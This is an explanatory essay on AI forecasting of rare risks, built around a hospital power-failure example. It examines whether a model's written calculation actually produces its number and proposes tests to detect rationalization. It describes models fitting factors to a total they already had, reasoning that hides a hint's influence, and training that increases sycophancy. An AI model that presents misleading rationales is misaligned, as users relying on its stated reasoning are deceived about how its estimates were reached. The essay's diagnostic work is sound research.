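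Many winning bots submit a different number from the one their reasoning ended with. Most winners combine several forecasts, adjust the result to correct for past errors and keep it between a minimum and a maximum, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Suppose five runs give 4%, 5%, 7%, 8% and 12%. The median is 7%, and a correction might lower it to 6%, a number that none of the five runs reached. The 6% may well be more accurate than any of the five forecasts.

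A minimum forecast that helps a bot in a contest could ruin a risk estimate. Suppose the bot raises every forecast below 1% to 1%. On the logarithmic scale, a forecast of 1% scores about one point lower than a forecast of 0.01% if the event doesn't happen, and 460 points higher if it does. The minimum protects the bot from a large loss, but it turns an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 100.

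### When a record doesn't carry over

A forecaster's record on one kind of question is evidence about its accuracy on another only if its method works on both. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price can be read as a probability. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that provides human superforecasts to clients, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices in its prompt. A forecaster that copies a good market will be accurate, but copying won't work for the hospital's backup power, because no market exists for it.

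Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute, and GPT-4.5 is an old model. *The copier line* offers broader evidence. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Their scores on these questions can't rule out copying, but they don't prove it either, because a careful independent forecaster might also fail to beat a good market.

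Good Judgment also cites a test by the Financial Times in which an AI system did as well as the market at predicting US interest rate decisions. According to its rationale for one decision, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." The rationale is weaker evidence than the correlation, since it may not describe how the system reached its number.

The superforecasters' side of the comparison also has problems. They made their ForecastBench forecasts in 2024, mostly alone, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable over time. Metaculus avoids the problem by giving both teams the same new questions, so its near-tie is better evidence that the best bots have caught up.

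Even a forecaster who copies nothing may do worse on other types of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Risk assessments include many of these because people want to know how much a safeguard would help. He also reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One surprise at 5% proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that a good record on other subjects doesn't transfer to AI.

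### Risks too rare for a record

Suppose one analyst puts the annual chance of a disaster at a plant at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The chance of 50 years without a disaster is 95.1% (0.999⁵⁰) under the first estimate and 99.5% (0.9999⁵⁰) under the second. If 50 years do pass without one, someone who initially thought the two analysts equally likely to be right would now give the second a 51% chance of being right.

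The plant would have to run for about 3,300 years without a disaster before its record favored the second analyst by 20 to 1. A single disaster would be much more informative than a year without one, since the first analyst thought it ten times as likely, but a risk assessment needs to be useful before a disaster happens. The shuttle's 135 flights could discredit the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 only because the true risk was near 1 in 100.

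A forecaster could instead build a record from many different rare events, but contests have too few questions for this. The spring 2026 Metaculus tournament had 297 scored questions. If every one had been about a 1-in-1,000 risk, there would have been a 74% chance that none of the events happened. At 1 in 10,000, that chance would have been 97%. The results would therefore probably not have shown which of the two estimates was right.

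*The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, a 2024 essay from the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, makes the same point about people. It argues that even after years of tournaments, superforecasters have seen too few resolved questions to learn to tell 0.1% from 1%. Its main example is a study in which superforecasters who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe debated people who feared it. After about 80 hours, the doubters' estimate had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. They may have been right to move so little, but we can't judge that from their scores on elections and wars.

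Researchers can sometimes create a record artificially. Alexander describes a plan to test AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on as many times as necessary. The researcher can then count how often a one-off event would have happened. The test would show whether a forecaster can handle such questions in a game, but researchers would still need to argue that the result carries over to a real power grid.

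### What a derivation lets people do

People often need to update an estimate, and they can't do that from the total alone. Suppose the hospital replaces a generator that fails to start 10% of the time with one that fails only 2% of the time. If the original estimate was 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1.5%, the new one is 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.3%.

This works only if the original factors were real estimates. If the 1.5% came first, the model could equally have written 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25. With the new generator, that calculation gives 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.15%, half of what the original factors give, even though both versions started from the same accurate total. A fitted calculation can therefore do harm even when the number it was fitted to is right.

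Combining estimates also requires knowing where they came from, because the same numbers can combine to give different results. Suppose three engineers each say there is a 70% chance that a pipe is leaking, and each would have said 50% without any evidence. If all three read the same gauge, the combined estimate is still 70%. If each has independent evidence, multiplying their odds of 7 to 3 gives 343 to 27, or about 93%.

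The FutureSearch essay goes further and argues that reasons and models are often more valuable than the forecast itself. It praises the forecaster Nuño Sempere's estimate, which combined a 30% chance that AI would bring a large and abrupt change with a rate of perhaps 2% per year if it did. Over ten years this implies 0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 5.5%. A critic who thinks the 30% should be 60% can double the answer and see exactly where the disagreement lies. The essay argues that contests discourage this kind of work because they ask so many questions. Participants in the study on AI catastrophe spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half on each.

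A commenter on the essay replied that rationales take a lot of work and that numbers alone are often enough. People use weather forecasts without studying the method, and they do the same with election forecasts when the forecaster has a good record. Numbers can also show a sudden shift in opinion, or show two people that they disagree and ought to talk. The commenter suspected that some officials ask for rationales only because they don't trust the numbers. If given rationales written by an AI, those officials might just complain that the reasons are invented instead.

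Cost is a weaker objection than it was in 2024, since a model can now write a rationale for almost nothing. But this also strengthens the commenter's last worry, because a rationale used to be some evidence that a person had spent time on the question. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* argues that public forecasts need reasoning convincing enough to change the minds of people with a lot at stake. A model trained to meet that standard would learn to persuade, and the reasons it gave could be unrelated to its number.

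FutureSearch sells forecasts with reasons attached, so it has an interest in the answer. But even Metaculus, which ranks forecasters by accuracy, chooses its Pros partly for how clearly they describe their rationales.

### Do people report their reasons any better?

It would be unfair to demand that a model accurately explain how it reached its estimate, because no human expert does. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described 52 shoppers who judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

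Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by thinking of a plausible reason why anyone would make them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well.

In a 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that the experimenters could see such effects only by comparing many people, while each participant saw only their own case. A shopper who picks a pair of stockings once cannot observe a tendency to pick from the right. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that reports are more reliable when people say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. A model likewise writes its reasoning before it answers, which is a reason to trust that reasoning more than an explanation it gives afterwards. The reasoning can still leave out things that affected the answer,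 as the thyroid diagnoses showed.

People's intuitive estimates also tend to be no better than simple formulas. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies, many on medical or psychological diagnosis, that compared experts' judgments with a fixed rule. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In these fields, an explicit calculation that determines the answer is usually at least as accurate as the expert, and anyone can inspect it. But researchers could test the rules only because thousands of patients had known outcomes, so the result doesn't show that formulas are better for risks with no record of outcomes.

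Daniel Kahneman doubted expert intuition and Gary Klein admired it, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had plenty of practice with feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. The engineer who has worked with generators for thirty years might meet them when estimating how often a generator fails to start, but not when estimating the chance of a once-a-century flood.

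### Do calculations make people trust a number more?

A fitted calculation does more damage if it makes readers trust an estimate more, and thin, mostly indirect evidence suggests that it does. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts, one of which included an irrelevant sentence with an equation. They tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher. People with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not, so the effect may depend on whether readers feel able to judge the mathematics.

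Experiments with AI advice have mostly tested explanations in words. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

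Neither experiment used risk estimates, and neither compared "1.5%" with "one or two percent", or 1.5% alone with 1.5% shown beside a multiplication. It is therefore still unclear how much a displayed calculation adds to people's trust in a model's risk estimate.

Admitting uncertainty seems to do little harm. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, showing some of them figures such as unemployment with a numerical range and others the figures alone. The ranges lowered trust only slightly. Lifland's fear that a disclaimer would lead readers to dismiss the AI 2027 forecast may have been exaggerated, though giving a range for an official statistic is a milder admission than saying that much of a model is guesswork.

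### When a record is enough

A company that runs 500 similar hospitals could safely ignore how its 1.5% estimate was derived. It would expect 7 or 8 power failures a year, but if the true figure were 4.5%, it would see about 22 and notice the error within a year or two. The company could rely on this record as long as the same system kept producing the estimates, the hospitals stayed much the same and nobody needed to know how a new generator would change the risk.

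No such record can confirm a 1-in-10,000 estimate for a single plant, but one may exist for its parts. Suppose the estimate is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02, for a power cut, a failed generator and a failed backup valve. In 500 trials of each part, engineers would expect 50, 25 and 10 failures, enough to catch a serious mistake in any of the three. The generator and valve trials would have to reproduce the conditions of a real emergency, since a valve that works in a routine test may fail during the storm that cut the power. The tests would also support the total only if it was calculated from those three parts. If the model produced 1 in 10,000 first and then factors to match, correcting one of them gives a new total that nobody has reason to believe.

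## How can a calculation that does the work be told from one that does not?

Before correcting one factor in a model's estimate, a user needs to know whether the model calculated the total from the factors. A single transcript can't show this, but the user can learn a lot by asking for the same estimate in slightly different ways. In the earlier hospital example, a 0.30 chance of a grid outage, a 0.10 chance that the generator fails to start and a 0.50 chance that nobody repairs it in time multiply to 1.5%.

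### Tests anyone can run

The quickest test is to redo the multiplication. If the model had written 0.40 × 0.12 × 0.50 = 1.5%, the correct product would be 2.4%, so either the model made an arithmetic error or the 1.5% came from somewhere else. A correct product is much less informative, because factors chosen to fit an existing estimate also multiply correctly.

The user can then ask for the final percentage alone in a new session, because a model may repeat an answer that is already in the conversation. Many models reason before giving even a short answer, so it helps to turn reasoning off if possible. If the answer is 1.5% again, the model doesn't need the written factors to reach that number, though they may still have produced it the first time. If the answer is 6%, writing out the factors probably changed the estimate, but this doesn't show which number is better.

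Two answers can also differ by chance. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran a forecasting system built on a small model twice on the same questions, changing only the random choices made in generating text. The two forecasts for each question differed by 6 percentage points on average, even though each was already the median of five attempts. Comparing two versions of a question therefore requires several runs of each. If the totals typically vary by about 30%, five runs of each version are enough to detect a doubling but far too few to detect a 10% change.

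A more revealing test is to change one input. In a new session, the user repeats the question and adds that this hospital's generator fails to start in 20% of outages. If nothing else changes, the total should double to 3%. If the model instead writes 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1.5%, it has halved the repair factor and kept the old total, which strongly suggests fitting. But the lower repair factor might be justified, since a generator that fails often could have a familiar fault that staff can fix quickly. The user can check by stating what causes the failures.

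A result of 3% shows that the total depends on the generator factor, but the model could still have chosen the original factors to produce 1.5%. The test is almost worthless in the original session because the model can copy the 0.30 and 0.50 and redo the arithmetic.

The user can also add evidence that should affect only one factor, such as news that the utility company has buried the power lines to the hospital. The chance of a grid outage might fall to 0.15, which would bring the total to 0.75%. If the model also lowers the generator factor to 0.07 and the repair factor to 0.40, the total falls to 0.42%. Burying the power lines doesn't make the generators more likely to start, so the model probably based all three factors on a general impression of how safe the hospital is.

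However, any extra text might shift the numbers a little. *The Corroboration Illusion* controls for this with a placebo. The researchers added balanced articles to each question, then measured the effect of misleading articles beyond the effect of the balanced ones. In the hospital example, the placebo could be a note that the parking lot has new lighting.

Finally, the user can repeat the original request and compare the factors across runs. Suppose four runs give these results:

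| Run | Grid outage | Generator fails | No repair in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.5% |

If the model produced the factors separately, combining factors from different runs should give totals that vary about as much as the real ones. Here the combinations range from 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.5% to 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 3%, while every real total is 1.5%. This suggests that the model fits the factors to that total.

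The factors might also vary because the model defines them differently in each run. In run 3, it may have counted every failed first attempt to start the generator, including faults that staff fix by trying again. In run 1, it may have counted only failures that persist, which would make the generator factor lower and the repair factor higher but leave their product the same. Defining each factor in the request removes this ambiguity. If all four runs give identical factors, the test is uninformative.

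### Tests that need access to the model

Researchers who can run the model themselves can stop it partway through its reasoning and force an answer. Published tests have mostly forced an answer before any reasoning or at intervals during it. For the hospital estimate, the most useful place to stop is just after the model has written 0.30. If it already answers 1.5%, it had internally settled either the total or all three factors.

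Editing the reasoning can help separate these possibilities. The researcher changes the 0.30 to 0.60 and lets the model continue. If it writes 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 3%, the later factors didn't adjust to keep the total at 1.5%. If it writes 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 1.5%, they did. This is the most direct test of fitting, because it checks whether the factors depend on the total. Changing the 0.10 to 0.20 after the model has written all three factors would only test whether the total depends on them. An edit can produce text that the model would never have written, so its response may not be typical.

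Researchers could also use a probe to check for the 1.5% before the first factor appears, but they would have to train it on many estimates with different totals. Even if the probe detected the 1.5%, the model might not be using that information.

### Measuring the flow of information

Jia and colleagues developed measures that don't require a new test for every kind of question. They treat each response as a prompt, written reasoning and an answer, and measure how much of the information that determines the answer passes through the reasoning.

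They measure sufficiency by the entropy H(A | C), which is how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading only the reasoning. The hospital calculation would score almost perfectly even if its factors were fitted to the answer.

Reasoning is complete if the prompt adds no information about the answer beyond what the reasoning provides. To measure this, the researchers block the model from attending to the prompt when it produces the answer, and compare its probabilities for each possible answer with and without the block. They calculate the difference as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is an answer's probability without the block and q is its probability with it.

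Suppose the prompt contains a consultant's earlier figure of 1.5% and the model's reasoning gives only rough ranges for the factors. The model normally gives "1.5%" a probability of 0.90 and "2%" a probability of 0.10. When the researchers block attention from the answer to the prompt, the model gives each 0.50. The divergence is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.50), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the prompt had no direct influence on the answer. To test necessity, the researchers instead block attention from the answer to the reasoning. A larger divergence should then mean that the model relied more on its reasoning.

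Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models that had changed their answers to science questions because of a hint. Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy measure correctly rated Qwen's reasoning as more faithful, as did two measures based on gradients, which estimate how much the answer would respond to a tiny change in each part of the text. But the blocking measure of necessity ranked the models in the wrong order. Comparing two models is a weak check, because a meaningless measure would rank them correctly half the time.

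These measures can also miss a fitted calculation. If the consultant's 1.5% led the model to choose 0.30, 0.10 and 0.50, its influence passes through the written factors, so the reasoning looks sufficient, complete and necessary. To detect this, researchers would need to test whether the consultant's figure affects each factor. A user can roughly test this by deleting the figure from the prompt and checking whether the factors change.

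### Changing what the model called decisive

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-consistency test for written reasoning. The tester notes which factors the reasoning presents as decisive, writes a new prompt that changes them, and gets a new answer. The score is 0 if the reasoning explains the difference between the two answers and −1 if it doesn't.

For example, the model might write that the hospital's risk is low mainly because the generator is reliable. The tester changes the prompt so that the generator has failed two of its last ten starts. If the estimate stays at 1.5%, the generator's reliability wasn't the real reason. The tester should also change a detail that is irrelevant under the stated reasoning, such as the hospital's name, and check that the estimate stays the same.

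The model can help design the test. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts a model to list the cruxes of a forecast, which are the points it depends on, and to write two contradictory premises for each. The premises must be about objective facts rather than beliefs or methods. For the hospital, they could be "the generator started in every test last year" and "the generator failed two tests last year." The tester can then give each premise to the model in a separate session and compare the estimates.

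A failed test doesn't always mean that the explanation was a rationalization. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) describes an "execution gap" in larger models, which can correctly explain how new information should affect a forecast but not fully apply it to the numbers. A model might have based its estimate on the generator's reliability and still raise the total only to 2% when the failure rate doubles.

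### Keeping the total out of the prompt

Preventing fitting is easier than detecting it. A user can ask for each of the three hospital factors in a separate session, without mentioning the total or the other estimates. Each question must state its condition, such as "If the grid fails, what is the chance that the generator does not start?" A short program then multiplies the answers.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting system built on this principle. The model reads one piece of evidence at a time and judges how strongly it supports each possible outcome, without seeing the other evidence or a running total. A starting estimate comes from historical data or from a separate request that contains no evidence. Code then combines this estimate with the model's judgments using a version of Bayes' rule.

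Because the formula is fixed, anyone can remove one piece of evidence, rerun the code and see how much it contributed. If removing a maintenance log raised the hospital's estimated risk from 1.5% to 2.2%, the log had lowered the estimate by 0.7 percentage points. Nobody would have to rely on the model's account of how important the log was.

*ForecastCompass* (2026) has the model first list up to five factors, with an instruction not to give any probabilities yet. This is simpler but offers less protection, since a model can arrive at a probability without writing it down.

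The choice of formula also leaves room for fitting. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* describes a system in which the model must choose a quantitative method, where one suits the question, before searching for its data. Code then calculates a base probability. In a test on 37 events, the base probabilities had a Brier score of 0.080 when the model chose the method first and 0.088 when it searched first. Choosing the method first also cut the average number of web searches from 23.9 to 11.7.

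The model then adjusts the base probability for circumstances that the method leaves out. It assigns each circumstance a number that multiplies the odds. For the hospital, a base risk of 1.5% equals odds of about 0.0152. If a severe storm forecast multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a new maintenance contract multiplies them by 0.8, the odds become 0.0183, which is a probability of about 1.8%. To avoid counting the same thing twice, the model checks that each circumstance is absent from the base calculation and doesn't overlap with the others.

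### Ranges and labels

An estimate is easier to check if each input has a range and a label for its source. The label can be "data" for measurements from this hospital, "reference-class rate" for a frequency among similar cases, or "judgment". The last column shows how the total changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Estimate | Range | Label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
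| Grid outage | 0.30 | 0.20–0.40 | Data | 1.0%–2.0% |
| Generator fails | 0.10 | 0.05–0.20 | Reference-class rate | 0.75%–3.0% |
| No repair in time | 0.50 | 0.40–0.60 | Judgment | 1.2%–1.8% |

In this invented example, the repair factor is the least well supported, but the generator factor affects the result most. Testing the hospital's own generator would therefore narrow the estimate more than consulting another expert about repairs. The total would be 0.4% if all three inputs were at their low ends and 4.8% if all three were at their high ends. Reporting only 1.5% would hide this wide range.

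Labeling each factor as data or judgment is useful only if someone checks the labels. A model can label a guess "data" as easily as it can invent a factor, so any factor labeled "data" should come with a source that a reader can open. For a factor that rests on judgment, the analyst can put the question to several models and send it to a person if the answers conflict. Clegg and colleagues propose a similar rule for safety-critical work, in which low agreement between automated evaluators triggers human review.

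### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also give its estimate before and after its working, which shows whether the number changed. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models from the company Cohere to give their chance of solving a problem, then reason and answer, and then give the chance that this particular answer is correct.

The two numbers have different training targets. If a model solves a problem in 6 of 8 attempts, the target for its confidence before reasoning is 0.75 in every attempt. The target for its confidence afterwards is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. For each number, the model earns a reward of 1 − (confidence − target)². It also earns a reward for correct answers, because otherwise it could earn a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

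The researchers compared CALIBER with methods that ask for confidence only once. The table shows the expected calibration error (lower is better) of CALIBER's second number and of the best of those methods on each set of questions.

| Questions | 7B model, asked once | 7B model, CALIBER | 30B model, asked once | 30B model, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
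| GPQA (science) | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.374 | 0.399 |

The models were trained only on mathematics, so the improvements on GPQA and TriviaQA are more impressive. The researchers also used the mathematics test questions to decide which version of each model to keep, which may make all the methods look better on mathematics than they are. The 0.023 for the 30B model came from a method whose confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

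Swapping the two training targets worsened calibration on all three unfamiliar question sets for both models. On mathematics, it slightly improved calibration for the 7B model and made it much worse for the 30B model. Matching each number to the information available when the model states it therefore seems to matter most on unfamiliar questions.

Reasoning moved the 7B model's confidence slightly in the right direction. On the unfamiliar questions, its confidence rose by about 5 percentage points when its answer was correct and fell by about 4 when it was wrong.

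A risk estimate could include two numbers in the same way. If the model put the hospital's risk at 1.5% before the calculation and at 4% after noticing that storms can flood the generator room, the calculation probably contributed to the second number. But if both numbers are in the same response, the model can choose factors that fit the first one. A user without a specially trained model should therefore get the first number in a separate session.

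### Do these methods improve accuracy?

Simply telling a model to break a question down did not help in 2024. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from that year, including GPT-4o, with 100 forecasting questions. Compared with a plain request, splitting the event into parts worsened the Brier score by 0.007, and building the estimate from rough component guesses worsened it by 0.008. Both differences could be due to chance. Prompts to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030, a statistically clear difference. The Bayesian prompts also produced more extreme forecasts, on average 20 percentage points from 50% instead of 13.

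Researching the parts separately may work better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a model write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to make the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The subquestion method scored better in 94.4% of random resamples of the data, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

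The whole improvement came from calibration. The forecasts were slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The method also involved more research, some of it done two days after the original research, so the gain may not have come from the decomposition. No formula linked the subquestions to Gemini's final forecast, so the forecast may not have depended on them.

The systems that use a fixed formula also did better than ordinary forecasting. With GPT-5.4, the one in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* had a Brier score of 0.123 on questions from Polymarket, compared with 0.134 for a version that searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose. When the researchers kept the rest of the system but let the model combine the adjustments in prose, the score worsened from 0.076 to 0.082. That test had only 37 events, so the difference could easily be chance.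 The researchers also didn't separately test the effect of running code.

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that separating the inputs helps. On one set of questions, their system had a better Brier score than an ordinary one using the same model and evidence (0.206 versus 0.269). Giving the ordinary system the same starting estimate and about the same amount of computation improved its score only to 0.250. But removing the starting estimate from their system worsened its score to 0.281, so judging the evidence separately did not help without a sensible starting estimate. Across five models, the Brier score improved for three and was about the same for the other two. Some of the questions involved finding existing facts rather than forecasting.

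None of these studies focused on risks as small as 1.5%. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cautions that a forecasting program may fail on new kinds of cases even if people can inspect it.

### What can still go wrong

Code can calculate a total correctly even when a model chose the inputs to produce that total. In the system that adjusts the odds, the model already has the base probability when it picks the multipliers. If the base is 20% and the model would have answered about 33% without the calculation, it can reach that figure by choosing an odds multiplier of 2. Chen and colleagues' system makes this harder by not showing the model the running total. But each request includes the forecasting question, so the answer the model would have given anyway could still influence every judgment.

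People can also fit a calculation to the answer they want. An analyst who gets 4% and finds it too high can rerun the sessions until the total looks right, much as NASA's officials picked the turbine that gave the answer they needed. This is easier to catch if the analyst fixes the formula and the number of runs in advance and keeps every result.

Breaking an estimate into parts also adds errors. The hospital calculation leaves out the chance that the generator starts and then runs out of fuel. If that adds 1 percentage point of risk, the true total is 2.5%, and estimating the three original factors more carefully won't reveal the omission. An experienced engineer's overall guess might include that risk.

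Models can also overstate the individual adjustments in a calculation. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* used another model to review GPT-5.4's adjustments to stock forecasts. The reviewing model rated 73% of them as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size, and it found overstatement much more often than understatement. If three multipliers should each be 1.2 but the model uses 1.5, the combined multiplier is 3.4 instead of 1.7. The reviewing model had access to the outcomes, which may have led it to mark some reasonable adjustments as wrong.

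Pres and colleagues recommend that developers train models to pass the self-consistency test. They acknowledge that a model might learn to avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious, unhelpful answers, so they would combine this training with rewards for being helpful and specific. They also cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

Such training could also produce consistent rationalizations. A model could pass the test for rationalization by learning to double its total whenever the generator's failure rate doubles, yet still choose its initial factors to fit whatever total the user seems to expect.

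Jia and colleagues tried a different approach. They trained a model on mathematics problems without hints, letting only its written reasoning directly shape what it learned from each attempt, and then tested it with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training, but when it did, its reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time. If that carried over to risk estimates, the consultant's 1.5% might still influence the hospital calculation, but a reader would be able to see that it did.
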